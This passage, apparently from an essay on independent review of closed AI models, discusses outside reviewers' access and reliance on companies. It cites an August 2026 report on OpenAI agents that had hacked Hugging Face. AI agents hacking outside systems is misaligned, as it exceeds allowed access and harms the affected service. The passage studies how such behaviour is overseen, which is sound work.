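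For closed models, the main alternative is to let outside reviewers see material that the public can't. In August 2026, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published a report on the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. In a statement that beSpacific (2026) reposted, they wrote that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Outsiders can't check this without the withheld material.

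Reviewers with access may still depend on the company for information. In its work on GPT-5, METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A reviewer can test such answers if she can choose which transcripts to read, rerun the agent from any point and publish disagreements. Without those rights, she sees more than a reader who is given three frames, but the company still chooses what she sees.
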